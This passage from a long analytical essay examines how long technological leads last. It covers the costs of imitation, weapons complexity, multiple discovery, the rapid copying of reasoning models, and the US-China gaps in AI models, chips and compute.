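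Patents did little to change this. Competitors copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of copying by 11 percent. The figure was about 30 percent for prescription drugs, because without a patent a rival could work out what was in a drug and start making it fairly cheaply. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying faster and cheaper by forcing the innovator to disclose its secrets.

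About one product in seven cost at least as much to copy as to create. Mansfield often traced this to the innovator's know-how, the detailed technical knowledge that comes from long experience with similar products and that patents don't reveal. Moses Brown had run into the same problem with his spinning machines.

The imitators in this study were also established firms, usually with their own laboratories and factories, so its figures measure the cost of copying for a well-prepared follower. A follower without laboratories and factories has to build them first, as the Soviet atomic project did even though it had a stolen design.

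### Why advanced weapons are harder to copy

Gerschenkron's idea has long influenced the study of international politics, where many scholars assume that rising powers can cheaply copy the weapons of leading ones. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this was true before the First World War but has become much less so because weapons have grown more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and every added component can interfere with the others. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, while the F-35 of 2015 needed 5.6 million.

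Complexity hinders copying in two ways. First, it raises the absorptive capacity a copier needs, meaning the ability to recognize, understand and use outside knowledge. This capacity consists of laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects. In 1914 a car factory could switch to aircraft with much the same tools and skills. But a stealth aircraft can lose its stealth if three screws stick out by less than an eighth of an inch, and few civilian factories work to such standards. The Soviet Union learned from an American spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

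The second obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through experience and cannot fully write down. An engineer may know that one design will be easier to manufacture than another without being able to explain why. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, each holding a small part of this knowledge, so a rival gains little by hiring or kidnapping one of them. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), an interview in *The Diplomat*, Mauro Gilli added that stolen designs may also be out of date or leave out how to fit the parts together.

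In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all others obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its naval chief had obstructed research on the turbines that such ships needed. Germany still matched the British design in three to five years, with help from its excellent steel and chemical industries. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

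In the late 1990s China began work on a stealth fighter, the J-20, to match the American F-22. Chinese hackers took some fifty terabytes of data, including designs for American stealth fighters, and China obtained an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. Between 2010 and 2015 it spent about $22 billion on developing an engine for its combat aircraft. But the J-20 entered service in 2017 with older, weaker engines. It had taken about twenty years, as had the F-22, so copying saved China almost no time. The Gillis put the saving in cost per aircraft at 14 to 20 percent, although the prices they quote, $100 to $120 million against $143 million, work out to a saving of 16 to 30 percent.

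The difference may be due partly to the countries doing the copying, as well as to the weapons. Germany in 1906 was an industrial power with world-class steel, while China in the late 1990s was still a poor country. Japan is a better test because it tried to copy both warships and fighter jets. It bought British warships, studied them, and by 1913 had two battleships that were faster and larger than their British equivalents. In the 1980s and 1990s, when it was rich and a leader in electronics, it built a fighter based on the American F-16 that was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much.

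The United States has even had trouble reproducing its own technology. By the 2000s it no longer knew how to make a material used in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and the staff had retired. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million. In 2017 the Air Force found that restarting production of the F-22, which had stopped only six years earlier, would cost $10 billion.

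Political scientists often objected that a sufficiently determined government will find a way to catch up, which was largely true of Stalin's bomb. Mauro Gilli answered that some skills take years to learn however much a government wants them, and that by the 1970s even a determined Soviet Union could no longer keep up with American technology. He did not claim that catching up was impossible, and his evidence on China stops around 2018. *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities*, a later opinion piece in The Spectator, claims that China has since matched or even passed the West. If so, its fighter program still took about 25 years to catch up, with the help of one of the largest espionage campaigns in history. Gilli's argument also fits some civilian products, such as the most advanced chip-making machines, where the lead has lasted.

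It fits a trained AI model less well, because the weights already contain the result of the trial and error that went into them. But training a better successor still requires skilled people and a good deal of unwritten knowledge.

### Being first and using a technology widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks debates about technological leadership pay too much attention to who invents things. In *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, a 2023 interview with Schneider, he argued that great powers rise when they spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy faster than their rivals do. Such a technology can improve work in many industries, but only after those industries reorganize around it. To use electricity well, for example, factories had to replace a central steam engine and its belts with a motor on each machine. This kind of reorganization has often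 taken four or five decades.

By this account, Britain pulled ahead more through the gradual spread of iron machinery across its economy than through its spectacular cotton industry. It had inventors such as James Watt, but its main advantage was its many ordinary mechanics who could install and repair machines.

The United States then passed Britain without leading in science. Germany had the most advanced chemical industry, but Americans spread interchangeable parts from one industry to another, including sewing machines and bicycles. Ding credits American universities, which trained practical engineers all over the country and worked closely with industry.

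He explains the failure of two later challengers in the same way. The Soviet Union trained huge numbers of scientists and launched the first satellite, but its planned economy was bad at spreading computers. Japan reached about 90 percent of American productivity and then stalled in the 1990s. Ding says this was partly because it trained too few software engineers, but he accepts that fiscal and monetary policy also played a part.

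Ding's theory explains why a lead in invention may not turn into a lead in power, and how a follower can pass a leader whose inventions it borrowed. It is less useful for predicting which country will do so, because the decisive technology and the right kind of engineer are easier to identify decades later. The theory also concerns productivity gains that build up over decades, whereas a weapon can give its owner an advantage well before the rest of the economy has changed, as the atomic bomb did.

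*Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay about a RAND report on AI, also attributes the loss of Britain's lead to forces that favored convergence and asks whether AI might work differently.

### India

Britain's lead over India, by contrast, kept growing. In 1750 Britain scored 10 and India 7 on Bairoch's index. By 1860 the ratio was about twenty to one, and by 1913 it was more than fifty to one. South Asia's share of world manufacturing output fell from about a quarter in 1750 to under 2 percent in 1900.

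Over the same period, Britain came to rule India. The East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army, won control of Bengal after a battle in 1757, and British rule lasted until 1947. The conquest began before Britain had much of an industrial lead, so that lead can't have been its original cause, but as the lead grew it helped Britain extend and keep its power. The United States and Germany protected their young industries with tariffs on British goods, but India could not, because Britain set India's tariffs and kept the Indian market open to British cloth.

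It is hard to say how much of India's decline British rule caused. China fell from 8 to 3 on the same index, and Britain defeated China in war but never governed the whole country. Competition from cheap machine-made goods must therefore explain some of the decline in both places.

A shortage of machines can't explain India's long lag either. Indian businessmen opened steam-powered cotton mills in Bombay in the 1850s, soon after Parliament legalized the export of the machinery. Sixty years later, India's manufacturing output per person was still lower than it had been in 1750.

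## Simultaneous invention, from the 1922 list to reasoning models

The Soviet Union stole a bomb design, and Samuel Slater memorized the plan of a spinning machine and took it to America. Better security might have prevented either, but it can't stop a rival from working out the same thing alone. Sociologists call it multiple discovery when people or teams independently make the same discovery or invention, and they have argued for a century about how common it is. Secrecy helps a leader little if rivals usually make the same discoveries within months, but a secret might last for decades if they rarely do.

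### The 1922 list and Merton's argument

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both came up with the theory of natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on February 14, 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray, according to an essay by Brian Potter excerpted in (Roughly) Daily (2025). In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the best-known early collection of such cases, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 cases of simultaneous invention and concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, regardless of who makes it.

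Another sociologist, Robert Merton, went further in 1961, arguing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). People had treated multiples as the curious cases and singletons, which only one person discovers, as the normal ones. One of Merton's examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished when he died. Other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing of his.

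Merton also pointed out that scientists worry constantly that somebody else will publish first. He took this as a sign that most singletons would have become multiples if the first discoverer had not published. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments. Merton still left room for genius, because he thought a great scientist makes discoveries that a large number of lesser scientists would eventually have made between them.

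Merton later added a qualification that his admirers often leave out. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who succeeded, but they seldom know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody can say how many competent people must work on a problem to make a solution likely within, for example, ten years. Merton worried that funders would cut "wasteful duplication" down to one or two teams per problem and find that the discovery never came. His qualification also matters for AI, because only a handful of companies can afford to work at the frontier.

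### What is wrong with the lists

Whether two inventions count as the same is partly a matter of taste. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* recalls that critics harshly criticized the 1922 list for being imprecise about this. Textbooks credit Carl Menger, William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras with independently discovering marginal utility (the value of one more unit of a good) in the 1870s, but in 1934 the economist John Hicks wrote that anyone who looks closely at the three resents seeing them lumped together. Don Patinkin later proposed comparing only the central message of each work. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* recounts that he used this test to deny that Michał Kalecki or the Stockholm School had anticipated John Maynard Keynes's general theory of employment. This objection matters less for a race between AI projects, because a rival can match the leader's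 system without having the same idea.

The lists also can't show how common multiples are, because their compilers looked only for multiples. The economist Matt Clancy says in *How common is independent discovery?* that the lists prove only that multiples are possible.

Chance can also produce such a list. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people, each reaching up to grab one of a thousand apples on a tree. Some apples get one hand, some get two or three, and many get none. If there are μ hands per apple on average, the share of apples with exactly k hands follows the Poisson distribution, e^(−μ) μ^k / k!. With an average of one hand per apple, the results look a lot like the multiples Merton collected for his 1961 paper, of which there were 264 by the economist Carolyn Stein's count.

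| Independent discoverers | Apples out of 1,000 | Merton's multiples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | impossible to list |
| One | 368 | not multiples |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four or more | 19 | 34 |

Simonton's *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his own papers, reports that the Poisson model predicts almost all the variation in both Merton's collection and the 1922 list. He then tested three explanations (chance, genius and the spirit of the times) on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance did best, and the spirit of the times came second. Simonton concluded that many possible discoveries are never made, like the 368 apples that nobody touches, so technical progress is far from inevitable.

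That lesson depends on the number of discoveries that nobody made, which can't be observed. Computer simulations of six versions of the process produced the same numbers of discoveries made two or three times, but different numbers that nobody made. A discovery can also be likely even when the process is random. If three hands reached at random for every apple instead of one, only about 5 percent of the apples would go untouched. Whether rivals will find a leader's discovery therefore depends on how many of them are looking for it.

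### Counting how often rivals collide

A fair count of simultaneous inventions needs a record of everything people worked on, including work that lost the race to be first. Structural biology, which studies the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, has such a record in the Protein Data Bank. Journals require researchers to deposit each shape in this shared archive before publication. The archive keeps the entry hidden until about the time the paper comes out, usually two to six months after the deposit.

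Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams deposited the same structure before any of them could see a competitor's. These races involved 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5 percent.

The method catches only near ties, because a team that would have finished a year later usually learns that it has been beaten and changes its project. Hill and Stein found that teams beaten earlier in their projects took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams beaten at the last moment, widened their work, and were more likely to use the winner's structure as a starting point. So somebody else would eventually have found the same structure in at least 5 percent of cases.

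Their survey of 822 structural biologists also weakens Merton's argument from scientists' worries. The biologists put the chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication at 27 percent, but it was about 3 percent. They expected the loser to get 59 percent fewer citations than the winner, but the actual loss was 21 percent. If scientists in other fields exaggerate as much, their fear of losing a race is weak evidence of how many races there are.

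Clancy collects several rates from elsewhere that are similar or lower. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to their current project, which implies about 2.5 percent per project if they were on average halfway through. The rate for patents looks lower still. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, so the patent office had to rule when two applicants claimed the same invention. It made 1,329 such rulings between 1998 and 2014, against about 6.3 million patents, or 0.02 percent.

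Some multiples escape these counts. Michaël Bikard wrote a program to find pairs of papers that later authors regularly cite in the same parentheses, which suggests that they regard the two as one discovery. *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge* (Bikard, 2013) began with 578 simultaneous discoveries, 39 of which came from a university and a company at the same time. The collection later grew to 10,927 pairs. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2026) used a new measure of how far a paper changes its field and found simultaneous breakthroughs that the standard measures miss.

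Clancy's own estimate starts from a 2 to 3 percent chance each year that someone else makes a given discovery. If that chance stays constant, the odds are better than even that nobody makes it within twenty years. But most discoveries are minor, and important ones seem to attract far more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If the annual chance were 10 percent, the chance that nobody makes the discovery within twenty years would fall to 12 percent. Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom* that the most promising projects attract the most competitors, and that teams therefore rush them and do them worse.

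Clancy thinks the discoveries most likely to be lost are those whose importance nobody sees beforehand. A leading AI project would have some secrets of this kind and others whose importance is obvious. Every competitor knows that it wants a model that can reason through long problems or do AI research, but few would think to look for a particular trick that keeps a training run stable. They might get by with a different trick, though, and then keeping the first one secret would have gained the leader little.

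War is a harsher test of simultaneous invention, because it cuts scientists off from each other's results for years. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 percent. The two sides' research also diverged, and the titles of their papers had less in common each year until the war ended. American and Soviet mathematicians diverged in a similar way during the Cold War. When contact resumed, Persi Diaconis of Harvard asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. However, Soviet physicists apparently did reinvent the two-stage hydrogen bomb. They knew exactly what they wanted, whereas a mathematician can work on almost anything.

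### Five teams and one discovery

How long a lead lasts depends heavily on which rival the leader has in mind. Suppose five equally good teams each make a certain discovery at a rate of 0.5 a year. A single team then takes two years on average, and its chance of success in the next month is the same however long it has been trying. Together the five have a rate of 2.5 a year, so the first success comes after about five months on average.

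The four remaining teams have a combined rate of 2 discoveries a year, so the next one follows after six months on average. Any particular rival takes two years on average and has a 13.5 percent chance of still lacking the discovery after four. A leader who fears that a reckless project somewhere will get the technology should plan around the six months, but one watching a single country or company has two years on average.

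A lead usually consists of more than one secret. If the leader has made five separate discoveries and a rival works on all of them at the same rate as before, the rival needs about 4.6 years on average to make all five, because it has to wait for the slowest one. If the four rivals share everything they find, they need about fourteen months.

The rate of 0.5 a year is an assumption, and it is much higher than any rate in Clancy's review. It seems reasonable only for discoveries that several well-funded teams are pursuing, as they were with reasoning models.

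### Reasoning models as a test case

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released a preview of the first prominent one, o1, on September 12, 2024. On the 2024 problems of the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, o1 averaged 74 percent, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o averaged 12 percent. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and that o1 improved with more of this training and when it spent longer thinking. It kept the details of the training secret and published only a few samples of o1's chains of thought.

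On January 20, 2025, 130 days later, two Chinese companies announced models that did about as well as o1. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same contest, and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5. Both companies published their methods, which were similar. Each gave a model problems whose answers a program could check, rewarded correct answers, and let the model develop its own way of reaching them. Neither ended up using a search through branching partial solutions or a second model to grade every step, although many outsiders had supposed that o1 needed such techniques.

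Some of the Chinese teams' work was their own. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek published a mathematics model trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1. After R1 came out, Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's heads of research, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. This is good evidence, because he had little reason to flatter a competitor. But OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would be copying.

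Published hints helped too. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google described STaR, a method in which a model learns from its own chains of reasoning when they lead to the right answer. The paper was public, and OpenAI's announcement later showed readers which branch of the literature to take seriously.

The remaining help was knowing that the method works. Before September 2024, a research manager who wanted thousands of chips for this kind of training had to argue that it might pay off. Afterward the manager could point to o1. Knowing that an answer exists removes the fear of a dead end and gives a team that has failed a reason to try again, though it doesn't reveal the answer. In 1939 George Dantzig, a student at Berkeley, came late to a statistics class, copied two famous unsolved problems from the blackboard, thinking they were homework, and solved both. The example has the weakness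 Merton pointed out, since nobody tells stories about students who mistook an unsolved problem for homework and failed to solve it.

The timing of the followers is some evidence of how much each kind of help contributed. DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model on November 20, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1's. Alibaba followed later that month, Google in December and Moonshot in January with k1.5. At the rate in the calculation, four rivals would have produced an average of 0.7 followers in 130 days, but four appeared. Some of the excess is because OpenAI had more than four rivals. Still, so many followers so soon suggests either that the field was already close to the discovery or that o1 prompted other labs to pursue it. DeepSeek, at least, was probably close already, because ten weeks is little time to start from nothing.

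The 130 days also understate OpenAI's lead, because they measure the time between releases rather than between discoveries. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which could solve simple mathematics problems, and in July 2024 it reported on a successor code-named Strawberry. If Q* was the beginning of o1, OpenAI had the idea at least fourteen months before R1 appeared. For most of that time it kept both its success and its method secret, and no rival released anything comparable. Once it showed the product, its lead over the nearest rivals lasted a few months. A company that sells its best system can hardly avoid revealing that such a system is possible.

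By 2026 some of the discoverers were AI systems. In February, for a project called First Proof, a group of mathematicians posted ten research questions they had already answered and kept their proofs encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the problems. OpenAI judged that five of its model's proofs were probably right. Most of the experts who reviewed the attempts by Google DeepMind's system accepted six of its proofs. Three problems were among both OpenAI's five and Google DeepMind's six.

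Rival companies' systems can therefore reach the same new results within days of each other. But an overlap of three is what one would expect by chance if one system solved five of the ten problems and the other solved six (5 × 6 / 10), so this case gives no sign that similar training makes systems find the same things. The mathematicians also chose the questions and guaranteed that each had an answer, so the systems did not have to decide what to work on, which is the step where isolated communities diverge most.

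### When one project is much faster

All of this evidence comes from people who worked at broadly similar speeds and could read most of the same literature. Merton's argument depends on those conditions, because a discovery becomes likely once its prerequisites are widely known and enough people are looking. If a leader's AI systems did most of its research and the leader published none of it, each new result would build on earlier ones that no rival had, and nobody else would be close to the next discovery.

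In that case delays accumulate instead of ending. Suppose the discoveries now come in a fixed order, each building on the last, and the leader makes five a year while each of four rivals makes one every two years. After two years the leader has made ten discoveries and a typical rival has made one, which the leader made nearly 22 months earlier. The rival's next discovery may well be independent, but it will also be out of date.

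Pooling helps the rivals, but not enough to catch up. If they share every result, they make two discoveries a year, so after two years they have four and are about fourteen months behind. Their raw lag keeps growing as long as the leader is more than four times as fast as any one of them. If the leader is slower than that, they gain on it, as four rivals sharing their work would against a leader that did twice as much research as each of them.

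## The American lead in AI chips and how far Chinese models trail

The gap between American and Chinese models is the closest available current measure of a first mover's lead in AI. Estimates from 2026 range from a few weeks to nine months. The American lead in compute is far larger, about nine to one, so the small gap between models needs explaining.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In April 2026 Stanford University's AI Index said the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". MeriTalk (2026) reported that the best American model was 2.7 percent ahead in March, and that the two countries had traded first place several times since early 2025. Less than three weeks later CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind.

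In September Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and the best of which are mostly Chinese, trailed closed models by about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

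Some of the disagreement comes from mixing percentages with months. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from the same month, scored 152.0, about 5 percent higher. But Google had a model at about DeepSeek's level by the end of March 2025, so DeepSeek was also about eight months behind. A percentage depends on where the scale starts, and it doesn't measure how long the leader took to improve by that amount.

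ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. These figures suggest that Chinese models are catching up on the tests used to measure the gap, but a percentage gap can also shrink because the best models already answer nearly every question correctly.

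The choice of tests matters even more. DeepSeek's own results made V4 look about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and included two that the developers could not have trained on. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of three models solved.

| Test | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest | 100 | 92 | 97 |
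| PhD-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Fixing bugs in public software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Abstract puzzles (mostly private test) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |

On the well-known public tests DeepSeek is nearly level. On the private ones, and on hacking, it is far behind.

CAISI turns such scores into months with a method from educational testing. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each question j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))). CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The lag is the raw lead in ability. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task.

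CAISI's later results showed a smaller gap. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model, released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, it matched one from February, a lag of four months. Z.ai had ranked the model's coding between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it did clearly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test.

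How far Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, trails the US frontier depends on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts it about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, and a little over five months behind on the Epoch index, which takes account of how hard each test is. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

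Mozilla's figure compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, and Mozilla campaigns for open models. The figure is probably sound for what it measures, though, because Epoch AI independently found that open models trailed by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. In the same period, open models were 8 points behind on Epoch's index. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch, so an 8-point gap would normally mean a lag of about seven months. The two estimates probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps. A follower can match a four-month-old model and still be many points behind if the leader has just released a much better one.

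Jumps also make any single measurement of the gap unreliable. After Kimi K3 came out, Chow wrote that the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks (*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, 2026). In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). By December 4, the same model trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026), presumably because newer American models had come out since.

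Forecasts of the gap have also been unreliable. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to a limited group of users in April, would score 161 on the Epoch index. Based on the trend, scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would reach that score in March 2027, or in late December 2026 at the earliest. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed it in October, six and a half months after Mythos Preview's release.

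All these comparisons use models' release dates. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before anyone outside the company did, and scaling01 thinks American companies wait longer than Chinese ones to release their best models, partly for safety testing. The lead inside the laboratories is therefore probably longer than the public one, as it was with OpenAI's o1, although nobody outside the Chinese companies knows what unreleased models they have.

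According to Epoch AI's index, the longest and most useful series, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The six-month gap in October 2026 is close to that average. The public lead seems to be about half a year and to have neither closed nor clearly widened in three years. Ahmed's nine months would be longer than average but within the range since 2023.

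### Nine times the compute

Parrack puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gives the United States 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 percent, a ratio of 5.3 to one. The two figures are a year apart and may count different chips, so their difference is weak evidence of a trend. Planned spending also favors the United States. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026.

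The ratio of American to Chinese compute overstates the advantage of any one American company, because American compute is split among more companies. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. If research speed grows as a power of compute, these estimates imply an exponent of ln 1.9 / ln 3.5, or about 0.51. Speed then rises roughly with the square root of compute, so a lab needs about four times the compute to work twice as fast.

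The reason is that research can only partly be done in parallel. Many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and someone has to think of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a similar formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, a lab with 3.5 times as much compute progresses about 1.76 times as fast. The agreement between the two formulas is mildly reassuring, but the exponent is a modeling choice in both, and no one has measured it experimentally.

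The exponent would also change if AI systems did the research, because the labor in Greenblatt's formula would then come from chips too. A lab with 3.5 times as much of both inputs would work 3.5 times as fast.

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies can't. If five American companies split nine units of compute equally and China puts its one unit into a single project, each American company has 1.8 times as much compute as the Chinese project. By the square-root rule, each company's research is then only about a third faster.

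The American advantage in running AI is easier to defend. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute to China's one, China spends half its compute on research, and one American lab matches that amount. The United States would then have 8.5 units left for deployment and China would have 0.5, which gives Parrack's figure of 17 times as much. If five American labs each matched the Chinese research effort, the ratio would fall to 13, and the United States could still run far more AI workers than China.

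### Export controls and the machine few can copy

Chips are hard to copy for the reasons the Gillis gave for stealth fighters, and much of the difficulty comes from the machine that prints circuits onto silicon with light. Finer circuits need shorter wavelengths, and the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with almost perfect mirrors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines.

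Two rounds of American policy put this equipment and the chips it makes out of China's reach. The first Trump administration cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and got ASML's EUV machines barred from China. In October 2022 and again in 2023, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools.

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, described the results to a congressional committee in April. Chinese chip factories have to print their finest layers in several passes with older deep-ultraviolet machines. Each extra pass costs money and can introduce errors that reduce the number of working chips per wafer. The main Chinese manufacturers still hope to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has started testing the first Chinese-made immersion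 deep-ultraviolet machine, the more advanced of the older types. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan thought practical use was probably years away.

Chinese chips made up 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and about half of them came from Huawei. Before 2023, Nvidia held 90 percent or more of that market. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chip, the Ascend 950PR, in 2026. Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and thinks the ratio might reach 17 by 2027. By his figures, the Ascend 950PR is still less powerful than an Nvidia chip from 2022, and the 750,000 chips would equal 94,000 to 150,000 of Nvidia's best. Huawei compensates by wiring many chips together, which uses more electricity.

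Chinese companies also get around the controls by smuggling chips, renting compute from data centers abroad, and distilling American models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. That is about a sixth of what Alibaba plans to spend on AI in an average year, so smuggling helps a few companies a lot but doesn't much change the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* points out that Washington could tighten its rules on each of these routes, and that China can match American compute in the long run only by building its own chip supply chain. China's leading developers keep naming compute as a core constraint.

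Whether the controls have worked is disputed. An article on Lawfare, a website on national security law, argued in July 2026 that three years of restrictions had not opened a durable gap, that the gap had instead narrowed, and that trying to preserve the lead this way may have made it shrink faster. Chan thinks the controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term but also set off a national effort that may speed up China's chip industry over the longer term.

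The evidence fits Chan better. The controls should be judged against a China that could buy as many Nvidia chips as it liked, but Lawfare compares the current gap with the earlier one. Nobody can observe that scenario, but Chinese companies would hardly be further behind in it. A half-year gap that has held steady through three years of extraordinary progress is at least consistent with the controls having had some effect. They could still hurt the leader later, if they lead China to get a working EUV machine years earlier than it otherwise would have.

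### Falling costs help both sides

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. According to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price of computing fell far more slowly, so cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the change.

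The falling cost of running a given AI capability helps followers. At a 13-fold drop per year, a group with a ninth of the leader's budget can afford to run today's frontier capability in about ten months, though the frontier will have advanced by then.

Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that falling prices also help the leading labs, whose own models get cheaper at every level of performance, and that open models are therefore less of a threat than they look. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. DeepSeek's cost advantage is much smaller than the usual talk of cheap Chinese models suggests.

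So falling costs make both leader and follower more capable but leave the ratio between them about the same. That ratio is mostly what matters in a contest between two countries. A steady ratio is less reassuring when a danger begins at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to build a hostile superintelligence, because each year brings that level within reach of poorer projects.

### What a ninefold shortage is worth in time

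How long a shortage of compute delays an AI project depends on how fast algorithms improve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

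Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher, took an eighth as many. Both estimates are speculative. Several leading Chinese models released that year took only about 4 × 10^24.

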